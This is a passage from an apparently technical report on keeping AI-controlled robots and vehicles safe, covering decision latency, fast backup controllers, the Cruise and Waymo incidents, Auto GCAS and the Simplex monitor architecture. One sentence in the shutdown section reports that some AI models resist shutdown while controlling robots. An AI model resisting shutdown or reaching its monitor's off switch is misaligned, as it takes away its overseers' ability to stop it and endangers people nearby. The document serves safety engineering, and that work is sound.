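The simulator can also count one long contact several times, so the 34 collisions may involve fewer than 34 people. Repeated counting doesn't affect the share of safe runs, since a single contact makes a run unsafe. But that measure is very strict. The robot touched an average of 1.79 hazards per real-time run, so many runs would have counted as unsafe even without a collision.

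The instructions also differed between the modes. The real-time prompt warned the models that longer moves increase risk, and the share of four-metre moves fell from 32.7 to 15.2 per cent. With shorter moves, the models had to make more decisions, 59.7 per run instead of 46.4, and the robot stood in the street during each one. The warning may therefore have added to the collisions.

Many of the collisions happened because the robot had no fast controller. It stood still while it waited for the model's decision, and no other layer could make it step aside or cancel a move that had become unsafe. The models took 18.9 seconds per decision on average, while a typical move lasted about one second, so the robot spent roughly nine-tenths of each run waiting. Even if a fast controller had prevented every collision during those waits, 6.38 per run would have remained, nearly twice as many as with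 the world paused.

Those remaining collisions are better evidence that old information is dangerous, because they happened while the robot was carrying out a decision based on an outdated image. The number per decision rose by about 50 per cent. Some may have begun while the model was deciding, but the pedestrians' failure to yield can't explain the whole increase, because the same scripted pedestrians appeared in both modes.

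Counting every contact equally can also make a safer robot look worse. When Claude Sonnet 5 went from its default effort to its highest, its collisions rose from 20.9 to 46.6 per run. But its collisions while acting fell from 8.9 to 1.8, and runs that ended in a vehicle collision fell from five of 36 to one. If most of the extra contacts were people brushing against a stationary machine, the slower, high-effort setting may have been safer. The 12-fold increase shows that a paused test misses a large source of risk, but it doesn't mean people would suffer 12 times as many injuries.

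### Learning to act despite a delay

A model can also learn to choose actions that suit its own slowness. Xu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with offline reinforcement learning, which uses recorded runs instead of trial and error. The first recordings came from a hand-designed navigation program that had information the model wouldn't have, such as each pedestrian's exact velocity. The researchers then added recordings of the partly trained model's own attempts. The model earned one point for each metre of progress, and lost ten points for a collision while acting and five for a collision while deciding.

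On two maps that weren't in the training data, the trained model had 2.0 collisions per 100 metres of progress, compared with 17.8 for the same model without training. Training also raised the completion rate from 25 to 87.5 per cent. A version trained only to imitate the navigation program completed as many runs but had 6.7 collisions per 100 metres.

All three versions had the same delay of three seconds per decision, so the gain came from better choices. The trained model covered 2.94 metres per decision instead of 0.62, so it stopped less often. The comparison used the easy setting, with the same kind of scripted pedestrians in training and testing, so the gain might be smaller on a real street. About one run in eight still ended in a collision with a vehicle.

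### A fast controller for a slow model

Another approach is to pair the slow model with a small, fast one, as Figure does in its humanoid robots. In *AsyncVLA*, Hirose, Glossop and colleagues (2026) ran a VLA with more than eight billion parameters on a separate computer and a 76-million-parameter network on the robot. The small network updates the robot's path eight times a second. It combines the large model's latest output with the image the large model used and a current image, so it can detect what has changed.

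The researchers trained the small network on deliberately outdated guidance and gave extra weight to recordings in which a robot suddenly changed course, for example to avoid a pedestrian. They then tested the two models together in cluttered places with people walking around, over a wireless connection that delayed the large model's output by 0.28 to 6 seconds. The robot reached its goal without a collision in 85 per cent of trials, compared with 45 per cent for the large model alone.

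When Hirose and colleagues moved the small network to the remote computer as well, the success rate fell to 30 per cent. The networks were the same, so most of the benefit seems to come from running the small network on the robot, where the connection can't delay it. But the robot's top speed was only 0.3 metres per second, so in six seconds it could travel at most 1.8 metres, compared with 12 metres for the robot in the simulated city.

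Peng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Brain, Fast Planner*, achieved a similar division without retraining the large model. A fast planner on a delivery robot proposes several short paths, and a vision-language model in the cloud picks one of them. The answer arrives 1.5 to 3 seconds later, when the robot has moved and the planner has a new set of paths. The robot then favours the new paths that most resemble the model's choice, using a score that can be written as:

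score = planner's score + λ × e^(−Δt/τ) × similarity to the model's choice

Here λ sets how much influence the model has, Δt is the age of its answer, and τ sets how quickly that influence fades. If τ is 4 seconds, an answer 2 seconds old keeps 61 per cent of its weight, and one 8 seconds old keeps 14 per cent. The version that worked best on the real robot uses the same decay but also caps the model's influence.

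On real pavements, a person had to take over 8.15 times per 100 metres when the robot followed the cloud model's outdated choices directly. The planner alone needed 3.49 takeovers, and the two combined needed 0.87. Outdated advice was worse than no advice when the robot followed it directly, but it helped when the robot checked it against the current scene. Peng and colleagues call any choice by the cloud model "safe by construction", because the planner proposes only paths it rates as collision-free. This depends on those ratings being correct, and even the combined system needed a takeover about every 115 metres.

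Other designs differ mainly in how they connect the two parts. *AsyncShield* (2026) adds an adapter on the robot without changing the cloud model, while *TIC-VLA* (2026) gives the fast part the age of the slow model's reasoning.

In all of these designs, the slow model's understanding is still out of date. *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (2026), which applies the method to humanoid robots, calls the remaining mismatch "context staleness" because the fast part combines a new image with an interpretation of an earlier one. This matters most for decision safety. Suppose a slow model has approved pouring boiling water into a mug, and a child then reaches for the mug. A fast controller trained to avoid collisions would keep the arm away from the child's hand, but it might go on pouring because it wasn't trained to recognize the water as dangerous.

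### Why permission has to come first

A robot that waits for a human reviewer faces the same risk as one that waits for a model. If the reviewer takes 20 seconds to approve a move, a pedestrian can walk 28 metres in that time, and the move may no longer be safe.

The robot that Peng and colleagues tested chose a path five times a second, so asking a person to approve every choice would mean 300 requests a minute. Their operator instead supervised the robot and took over when it was about to leave the pavement or hit something. This requires constant attention and the ability to react in time.

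A reviewer can help only if the robot can wait safely for the answer, or if the answer arrives while the robot still has time to act on it, including the time it needs to stop. A delivery robot can ask for permission before it leaves the depot or at the kerb before it crosses a busy road, but not when it is halfway across.

For those moments, the operator has to decide in advance which roads the robot may cross, how fast it may move near people and how much distance it must keep, with a margin for outdated sensor data. The operator sets these limits without seeing the particular street, so they have to be more cautious than a reviewer's decision on the spot might be. The robot also needs a fallback for when no answer comes. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* notes that developers rarely specify whether a robot should hold its position, continue its last command or retreat while a model reasons,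 and that the layers below the model must enforce the choice. The same applies while a robot waits for a person to answer, and holding its position would be a poor fallback in the middle of a road.

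## Driverless cars: when stopping is not the safe choice

Whether it is safer for a driverless car to stop or to move depends on the situation. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis waited at junctions and in traffic lanes until remote staff confirmed that they could go on. Some of them blocked fire crews. Two years earlier in the same city, a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian and stopped. It then pulled over to get out of the traffic, dragging her along the road.

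### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

Much of the public evidence comes from a redacted analysis that Cruise (2024) commissioned from the engineering consultancy Exponent and later filed with a California regulator. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) merged Exponent's timeline with one from the law firm that investigated Cruise's dealings with regulators, and drew safety lessons that neither firm had been asked to draw.

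At about 9.29 pm, the empty Cruise car was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars drove towards a crossing on the far side of the junction. A woman stepped onto the crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal, passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car.

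| Time from the Cruise car's contact with the pedestrian | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9 seconds before | The pedestrian steps onto the crossing | 2.5 m/s |
| 2.9 seconds before | The Nissan hits her | 7.9 m/s |
| 0.78 seconds before | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead | 8.2 m/s |
| 0.25 seconds before | The software sends commands to brake and steer | 8.5 m/s |
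| 0 | The front bumper hits her, and the software registers a side impact | 8.3 m/s |
| 1.78 seconds after | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 seconds after | The car starts to pull over | Up to 3.4 m/s |
| 5.8 seconds after | A mismatch between the wheels triggers a stop | Slowing |
| 8.8 seconds after | The car comes to rest | 0 |

The software had detected the pedestrian 38 seconds before contact and tracked her correctly until the Nissan hit her. About two seconds before that first impact, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either path would conflict with the Cruise car's, so it did not account for where the Nissan might throw her.

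After the first impact, the software recognised her only intermittently. The car still braked, because its sensors detected something in the road and the software treated any unidentified object as a possible person. The more serious error was about her position. Just before contact, the laser sensors detected only one raised leg, bent towards the neighbouring lane, and the collision software registered the impact as something hitting the side of the car.

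The car's response depended partly on the location of the impact. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but the supposed side impact led the car to try to pull over in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its digital map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the spot and the car kept moving. It dragged the pedestrian about 6 metres. One of its cameras had her legs in view the whole time, but the software never identified them. The car stopped only because one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Otherwise, according to Koopman, it might have dragged her up to 30 metres.

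Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Cruise had defined five levels of malfunction, each with its own fallback, ranging from finishing the shift at the mildest level to stopping quickly in the lane at the most severe. These levels depended on what was wrong with the car, whereas the collision response depended on an estimate of what had happened outside it, and that estimate was wrong.

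Engineers call the stopped state at the end of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the name is misleading, because the industry definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and the remaining risk may be far from minimal. He argues that the car should have waited for its remote staff. They connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car had set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping. He suggests that criticism of earlier incidents, in which stranded robotaxis blocked traffic, may have encouraged designers to make the cars clear the road quickly.

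Cruise then changed the software, and according to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the updated car would have remained stationary in the same situation. Staying still is right when a collision has left a person on the ground, but it would be a bad general rule, because a car that has been hit lightly on a railway crossing needs to move.

### Irreversibility and the last safe moment

An action is irreversible if the agent cannot later restore what mattered about the earlier situation without unacceptable delay, expense or harm. The Cruise car could have driven back 6 metres, but that would not have undone the pedestrian's injuries and would probably have made them worse.

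Harm can also become unavoidable before it happens. A moving car needs some distance to stop, which is given by:

d = vτ + v²/(2a)

Here v is the car's speed, τ is the delay before the brakes take effect, and a is the rate at which they slow the car. The car covers vτ during the delay. Braking then takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a). With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 5 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 5 metres during the delay and 10 while braking, for a total of 15 metres. At twice the speed, it needs 50 metres to stop.

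Suppose this car is travelling at 10 metres per second and a person is lying 16 metres ahead, with no room to steer around them. The state is still viable, because the car can stop with a metre to spare. If it doesn't brake, it uses up that metre in a tenth of a second. At 14 metres, no available action prevents contact. If the software orders full braking then, the car still hits the person about 1.9 seconds later at 3.2 metres per second.

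During those 1.9 seconds, the car is within the speed limit and touching nobody, so a wrapper that checks only for speeding or contact would detect no violation. To prevent the collision, the wrapper has to act before the gap falls to 15 metres. Braking late still cuts the energy of the impact to a tenth of what it would be at full speed. The boundary between avoidable and unavoidable collisions is harder to find when the car can steer and other people are moving, and shields rely on computing it from a formal model.

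In the Cruise case, Exponent calculated that the software had to order braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact to avoid hitting the pedestrian. She landed in the lane at that moment, which left no time to detect her. The software ordered braking 0.53 seconds later, after the car had covered about two-thirds of the distance to her. With the half-second delay and moderate braking of the earlier example, a car travelling at 8.2 metres per second needs almost 11 metres to stop. To stop within the available 6.5 metres, it would have to be travelling at less than 6 metres per second.

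The car's last chance to avoid the collision therefore came while its lane was still empty. Exponent's own speeds and times suggest that the car could have stopped in time if it had reacted when the Nissan hit the pedestrian. It was then about 23 metres from the eventual point of contact, and with the same delay and braking it could have stopped in about 10 metres. Exponent nevertheless concludes in its summary that the collision may have been unavoidable even with that reaction. This conclusion is more convincing for a human driver, who by Exponent's estimate needs two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

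When the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the Cruise car had a green light and was well below the speed limit. Koopman identifies a possible earlier violation, though. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian on a crossing. The car instead more than doubled its speed while she was in its lane, because the software predicted she would be gone by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, but slowing down would have left more room for an event the software had not predicted.

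Whether a state is viable depends on what others might do, as with the robot arm and the running child. The software's predictions did not allow for a collision in the next lane sending someone into the car's path.

### The power cut of December 2025

The power cut began with a fire at an electrical substation and affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed, a precaution Waymo introduced in its early days. On the day of the power cut, the cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights, but their requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Fortune (2025) described videos of cars that stopped in the middle of a junction, forcing other drivers to swerve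 around them.

Just over 800 Waymo cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 pm, a company spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site. The company had about 70 remote assistants, spread across Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes during the outage, and some cars stopped more than once. In more than 96 per cent of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, someone retrieved it.

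Most of the stops were therefore delays rather than breakdowns, but a delay can be serious when an ambulance is behind the car. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

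An example with invented request rates shows how quickly such a backlog can form. Suppose 70 assistants take two minutes to answer each request, so together they can answer 35 a minute. If each of 800 cars drives for half an hour between requests, about 25 requests arrive each minute and the assistants can keep up. If the lights go out and each car drives for only ten minutes between requests, the queue grows until about 380 cars are waiting, for an average of 11 minutes each, and only 350 are still driving. Tripling how often a moving car needs help therefore raises the wait from almost nothing to longer than the drive between requests.

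Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 pm. It later updated the fleet's software to give cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. By March 2026, the company could send instructions to the whole fleet during a widespread outage, so cars no longer had to contact remote staff at each dark traffic light (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company also trained its hotline staff further and introduced a system for deciding which problems to handle first. But according to SFCTA, its representatives declined at a city hearing to disclose the ratio of remote staff to cars or when they would increase capacity. Without that information, outsiders can't estimate how large a surge the company could now handle.

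The changes address dark traffic lights, but other events have since stranded the cars. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, and that some ran out of power and needed towing. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that the company paused its service in the city in November 2026 after several cars caused traffic jams on flooded streets.

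At the March hearing, a Waymo representative said the company's cars in San Francisco had 88 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers. That is a large benefit, and the cars' caution may contribute to it, but crash statistics don't include harm to a patient whose ambulance arrives 40 minutes late.

### Failures shared by a whole fleet

Suppose each of 800 cars is stalled 1 per cent of the time, for unrelated reasons. On average, eight cars are stalled at any moment, and there are almost never more than 20, so a small team can handle them. But if the cars run the same software and the same event affects them all, hundreds can stall within an hour, and the operator can't use the average to work out how large a team it will need.

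A fleet-wide failure needs both a shared weakness and a shared trigger, such as a storm, a network outage or a faulty software update, so identical software doesn't always make cars fail at the same time. All 950 of Cruise's driverless systems had the defect that led to the dragging, but the trigger was a collision with a person low on the ground in front of the car, which would normally affect one car at a time. The power cut, by contrast, reached hundreds of cars in one afternoon.

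A weakness that every car shares can still be hard to find. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and its cars had driven just over five million miles in total. If such collisions occur at random at a constant rate, a fleet with this defect would have only a 5 to 39 per cent chance of having at least one in five million miles.

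Cars in a fleet can also obstruct one another. Smith observes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others during the power cut, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent. He also points out that if the power cut had disabled all wireless communication, the cars could not have received any remote help. Adding remote staff would not solve that problem, because every car would lose contact at once.

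Shared software makes repairs faster. Waymo could correct how its cars behave at traffic lights that have lost power with one update, whereas a city can't retrain thousands of human drivers overnight. A faulty update would spread just as fast, so an operator might try each update on a few cars first. The trial would reveal problems that occur in everyday driving, but it could easily miss one that appears only when a third of the city loses power.

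### Why "do nothing" is not a fixed fallback

Doing nothing is often an adequate fallback for a software agent, because a blocked command usually leaves the data unchanged. An exception is a trading agent that stops while holding a large investment in a falling market. But programmers can divide many tasks into steps that either finish completely or have no effect, which gives the agent safe places to stop.

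A car has no single fallback that is always safe. Standing still is safe in a depot and usually safe at the kerb, but dangerous on a motorway. A drone that stops its rotors falls, and one that hovers uses up its battery. If a child runs under a pan of hot oil that a robot is carrying, freezing leaves the oil above the child and letting go is worse. The robot has to move the pan away without spilling it, then find a clear surface to put it on. A fixed fallback can work well against a narrow danger, such as a fighter aircraft flying towards the ground, but a general-purpose machine needs one that depends on its situation.

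The choice of fallback also depends on perception, which may have failed already. After a collision, a car can stay where it is and block the road, or move and risk injuring someone underneath. Let p be the probability that someone is there. If moving would then do 1,000 times as much harm as blocking the road, moving is the better choice only when:

p × 1,000 < 1

This means that p must be below 0.1 per cent. A car that has just hit an unidentified object can rarely establish that, which supports Koopman's argument for waiting. At a dark traffic light, a car with a clear view can have much stronger evidence that nobody is in its way, and the harm from waiting grows as more cars block the junction.

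Waiting for remote help is therefore a better fallback after a rare collision than during a citywide power cut. A car that may need confirmation at a traffic light that has lost power could request it a block away and pull over if no answer comes, much as a delivery robot asks for permission at the kerb before crossing.

Smith wants the industry definition of a minimal risk condition to include a minimum standard. The industry's definitions also place driverless cars at level 4, meaning the system can reach such a condition without a human driver taking over. Smith says that if a car awaiting remote help simply pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, it is arguably more accurate to classify it as level 3, which requires a person to be ready to take over.

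### Shutting down a machine that is moving

An operator can usually shut down a software agent by ending its program, which stops both its decisions and its actions. Ending the program that drives a car at speed leaves the car moving with nothing to steer or brake it. Shutting down a physical system safely therefore involves ending its task but continuing to control the machine until it reaches a safe state.

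When Waymo shut down its service during the power cut, its protocol was to get passengers to their destinations, so it did not immediately cancel trips in progress. It told cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. Taking the fleet off the road required the cars to keep driving. Ordering every car to halt on the spot would have been faster, but would have left many more of them blocking the streets.

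A shutdown order for such a machine must specify an acceptable final state and a time limit for reaching it. Without a time limit, a car could keep looking for a better parking space indefinitely. Even with one, an operator may find it hard to tell a necessary delay from a refusal. Researchers have reported that some AI models resist shutdown, including when they control robots and have instructions to allow it.

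One safeguard is to send the stop order to a separate controller that immediately takes over from the model and brings the machine to rest, so the model can't affect whether or when it stops. But the controller still has to identify a safe place to stop, and if it relies on the same sensors and map as the model, it can make the same mistake. A separate controller using the Cruise car's position estimate and map could also have pulled over.

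## Fighter aircraft: a simple backup that overrides an untrusted controller

Since 2014, some American F-16 fighters have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a separate controller that takes over from the pilot to prevent a crash. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His jet went into a dive, falling from about 5,200 metres to about 2,400 in less than ten seconds (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021). The cockpit gave a warning to pull up, and his instructor called him three times over the radio. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, recovering the jet less than 3,000 feet (about 900 metres) above the ground.

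The warnings could work only if the pilot was conscious, but the automatic recovery depended only on whether its own manoeuvre would still clear the ground, regardless of why he had stopped flying the aircraft.

### The Simplex architecture

Auto GCAS is an example of the Simplex architecture, which engineers first used to try out new control software on machines where a fault could be dangerous. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) is an early report on it. A primary controller that is capable but has not been proved safe runs the machine. A simpler backup controller can bring the machine to safety, and a monitor switches to the backup before it is too late for that. The primary controller can be a neural network or a person, and in the F-16 it is the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues use the term runtime assurance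 for the wider family of mechanisms that check and correct an unverified controller while it operates.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a program that sorts a list. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove it for a fast one. They can let the fast program rearrange the list, then check that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The user always gets a correctly sorted list, even if the fast program is full of errors.

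Such a check is rarely possible on a physical machine, because there may be no way to tell whether a command is correct. Sha's solution is a weaker check of whether the machine would still be recoverable after carrying out the command. If it would not be, the monitor rejects the command.

Let x be the machine's current state and u the primary controller's command. F(x, u) is the next state that a model of the machine predicts. S is a set of permitted states that the backup, once in control, never leaves. The switching rule is:

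if F(x, u) is in S, carry out u; otherwise, carry out the backup's command

Suppose the machine starts in S. If the monitor accepts the command, it has already checked that the next state is in S. If it rejects the command, the backup keeps the machine in S. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the machine stays in S.

This argument holds however the primary controller chose its command. Engineers have to prove only that the backup keeps the machine in S and that the monitor and the switch work correctly. They can retrain or replace the primary controller without repeating the proof. This is valuable for learned controllers, because complete verification of realistic systems containing them remains out of reach, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026).

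In an invented example, a cart drives towards a wall at 10 metres per second. The backup brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 metres to stop. The monitor checks a command every tenth of a second, during which the cart travels 1 metre. When the cart is 11.5 metres from the wall, the monitor accepts a command to keep going, because the remaining 10.5 metres will be enough to stop. At 10.5 metres it rejects the same command, and the cart stops half a metre from the wall. A monitor that checked only whether the cart could stop from its current position would have accepted the command at 10.5 metres, and the cart would have hit the wall at about 2.2 metres per second.

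The proof holds only if the real machine behaves as the model F predicts. Sha adds three conditions for the software: faults in the primary controller must not corrupt the backup or the switch, the backup must run on time, and it must keep working despite the faults the designers assumed could occur.

A weak backup also restricts the primary controller, because the monitor has to intervene earlier. The Boeing 777, for example, has complex normal flight software and a backup that uses control laws from the older 747. Sha explains that the normal software should keep the aircraft within the conditions the backup can handle. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) describes a system for mobile robots that reduces this restriction by switching among several backups. The system remained safe under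 deliberately introduced faults and with a primary controller trained by imitation.

Some designs don't require a proof for the backup. Hobbs and colleagues describe systems in which an unverified program proposes complete recovery paths and the monitor checks each one. If the program fails to find a new path, the machine follows the last one that passed. Safety then depends more on the monitor, since it must identify safe paths on its own.

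Simplex can also protect software agents. *GURU* (2026) describes a system for automating engineering work. Its rules engine chooses between the output of learned agents and that of a validated program, such as an equation solver. Other wrappers adjust a command instead of switching controllers. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies this approach to an experimental F-16.

### How the F-16 system decides when to act

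For a jet, the set S is hard to compute in advance because it depends on the aircraft's speed and angle and on the ground below. Auto GCAS instead keeps predicting what would happen if it started its recovery manoeuvre immediately. Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the US Air Force and NASA, says on its *Auto GCAS* page that the prediction uses navigation data, the aircraft's known performance and an onboard digital terrain map.

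The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain plus a safety buffer. If they intersect, it rolls the aircraft until its wings are level and pulls up at 5g. As soon as the aircraft is certain to clear the ground, the system ends the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot. The pilot can also interrupt the manoeuvre or start one by hand. The student over Arizona regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled up harder himself.

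An invented example shows how the timing works. A jet dives at 45 degrees over flat ground at 200 metres per second, so it loses about 141 metres of height every second. Suppose that rolling level takes one second, and that the pull-up then bends the jet's path upwards with a net acceleration of 4g, since gravity cancels about 1g of the 5g pull. The path follows a circle with radius:

r = v²/(4g) = 200²/(4 × 9.81) ≈ 1,020 metres

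The jet loses r × (1 − cos 45°), or about 300 metres, during the pull-up. With the 141 metres lost during the roll, the recovery has to start at least 440 metres above the ground.

Starting the recovery much higher would annoy pilots, who often fly low on purpose. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that a recovery was not a nuisance if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. For the jet in the example, this means the recovery should start between about 440 and 650 metres. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so the system seldom interrupts one.

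### Why preventing collisions comes last

The designers ranked the system's goals in an unexpected order: do no harm, do not interfere, and then prevent collisions. The system must not start a recovery while the jet is landing, refuelling in the air, or flying too slowly for the manoeuvre. It also stays inactive if a component it relies on has failed, because with a faulty navigation unit, for example, it could roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground.

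Pilots can turn the system off or choose smaller safety buffers for low flying. During development, one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch it off. The designers therefore kept false alarms very rare, even though a less sensitive system may miss some real collisions. Hobbs and colleagues contrast this with lift doors, where a false alarm does little harm but failing to detect a person could be serious.

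This order of priorities suits an aircraft with a trained pilot, who can usually fly safely without help. It would suit a robot controlled by an untrusted AI model less well, because if a sensor failed and the wrapper stayed inactive, the unverified model would have sole control. The robot would usually do better to slow down or move to a safe position. Its model should also have no access to the wrapper's off switch.

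### Aircraft and pilots saved

Before the system entered service, its tests included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the US Air Force's fighters. The command counted four saves by May 2016. In May 2019, Edwards Air Force Base reported that the system had saved seven aircraft and eight pilots. In July 2021, the Air Force Research Laboratory raised the total to ten aircraft and 11 pilots, with the most recent confirmed save in July 2020.

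Later figures differ slightly. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division repeated the higher count in December 2026, when she announced that Israel would fit the system to its F-16s.

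These totals leave out any crashes that the system failed to prevent, so they can't establish its success rate. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of accidents in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Such accidents account for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024). Individual cases are also strong evidence, because an unconscious pilot in a steep dive had almost no other chance of survival.

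### What a kitchen robot would need

Auto GCAS has to prevent only one kind of accident, hitting the ground. Engineers know how an F-16 responds to its controls, and surveyors have mapped the terrain in advance. One manoeuvre, rolling level and climbing, works in nearly every case. A kitchen robot has some of these advantages, mostly when it isn't holding anything.

A designer can build a wrapper against a single kitchen hazard, such as a robot's arm striking a person, but burns, cuts and food allergies would each need their own specification. A robot handing a knife to a toddler may never come near the boundary of a safe set S defined by motion alone, so the monitor would not switch to the backup.

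The arm is fairly predictable because its manufacturer can measure its weight, strength and braking. But the arm also moves objects whose weight and grip it can only estimate, and liquids that slosh when it brakes, so a backup that has worked perfectly with an empty hand could spill a full pan.

A map would help with the walls and the worktop, which stay in place as hills do. But a child can walk into the kitchen at any time, so the monitor has to rely on the robot's sensors. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the architecture to perception, and notes that using different algorithms or types of sensor makes shared failures less likely. Even so, the monitor and the primary controller could both miss a child behind a cupboard door.

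The recovery manoeuvre is the hardest condition to meet. An empty arm can usually brake, but an arm carrying hot oil has no single response that is always safe. A robot could have several backups, just as an Air Force system for avoiding collisions between aircraft considers nine manoeuvres. With several hazards, though, the safest response to one may increase the danger from another. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and enter a forbidden zone. A system that deals with the more urgent danger first might avoid the ground by climbing into the zone. A kitchen robot that pulls a pan away from a child might move it towards someone else.

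A backup is trustworthy only if it can reach a lasting safe state from every position in which the monitor leaves the primary controller in charge. It must do this in the time available and with the information the sensors provide. A robot arm holding nothing at a fixed workbench could meet this standard, but a robot cooking dinner with a child nearby probably couldn't. Even a good backup doesn't make an unreliable primary controller useful, because a robot that keeps heading for danger would spend most of its time under the backup's control. Hobbs and colleagues therefore regard runtime assurance as an addition to confidence in the primary controller, not a substitute for it.

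### Neural controllers on a pendulum and a rover

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested the architecture with neural networks as the primary controllers. They split one computer into two isolated parts, with the neural network in one and the monitor, the backup and control of the motors in the other. A fault or an attack in the network's part therefore couldn't directly alter the safety software.

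In the first experiment, a motor swung a horizontal arm to keep a pole balanced upright. The primary controller was a small neural network with 769 parameters, and the backup used a standard formula from control theory. The researchers estimated which combinations of arm and pole angles and speeds the backup could recover from. They combined these measurements into an instability index, which is 0 when the system is balanced and 1 at the estimated limit of recovery.

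The monitor checked the index every two milliseconds and switched to the backup if the index reached 1. It returned control to the network only after the index fell below 0.1, which prevented rapid switching between the two. When the researchers pushed the pendulum, the network's response made it less stable. The monitor switched to the backup, which restored the balance, and the network resumed control.

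The monitor also switched to the backup if the network's output was late. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest complete cycle took 3.976 milliseconds, just under the 4-millisecond limit. A much larger network on the same computer could easily exceed that limit, which would leave the backup in control most of the time.

The guarantee was incomplete because the monitor checked the current state rather than the predicted next one. The same shortcut sends the cart into the wall in the earlier example. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a full guarantee requires the prediction, but they left it out because the time limit was tight and their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious. They report that the problem never occurred. They also tested points along the edge of that region in simulation, varying the model's parameters by 5 per cent, and found no unrecoverable states, though testing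 a sample of points can't rule them out.

The second experiment used a wheeled rover in a laboratory corridor about 20 metres long. A neural network steered it, and a laser scanner measured the distance to walls and obstacles. As the rover approached an obstacle, the backup limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and then stopped it. The researchers tested these limits by driving the rover towards a wall at close to its top speed of 3 metres per second, and it stopped without hitting the wall.

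In normal runs the network drove at no more than 1 metre per second and reached the end without triggering a stop. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within a tenth of a second. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The rover began to weave, which the researchers attribute to the network never having driven that fast, but the backup slowed it near the walls and it completed the course.

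The rover's protection had no proof comparable to the pendulum's. The wheels slipped on the corridor floor, so the researchers set the speed limits by experiment, and a different floor could require different limits. They also kept the side zones small to avoid constant false stops in a corridor only two metres wide. They justified the small zones partly by the network's normal speed limit of 1 metre per second, but the simulated attack exceeded that limit.

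Nesti and colleagues describe individual runs and don't report how often the system would fail over many trials. An operator had to acknowledge each full stop before the network could drive again. That is easy with one rover in a laboratory, but it would recreate the problem of the stalled taxis if hundreds of machines stopped at once.

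## Shields and gatekeepers: safety proved in a model of the world

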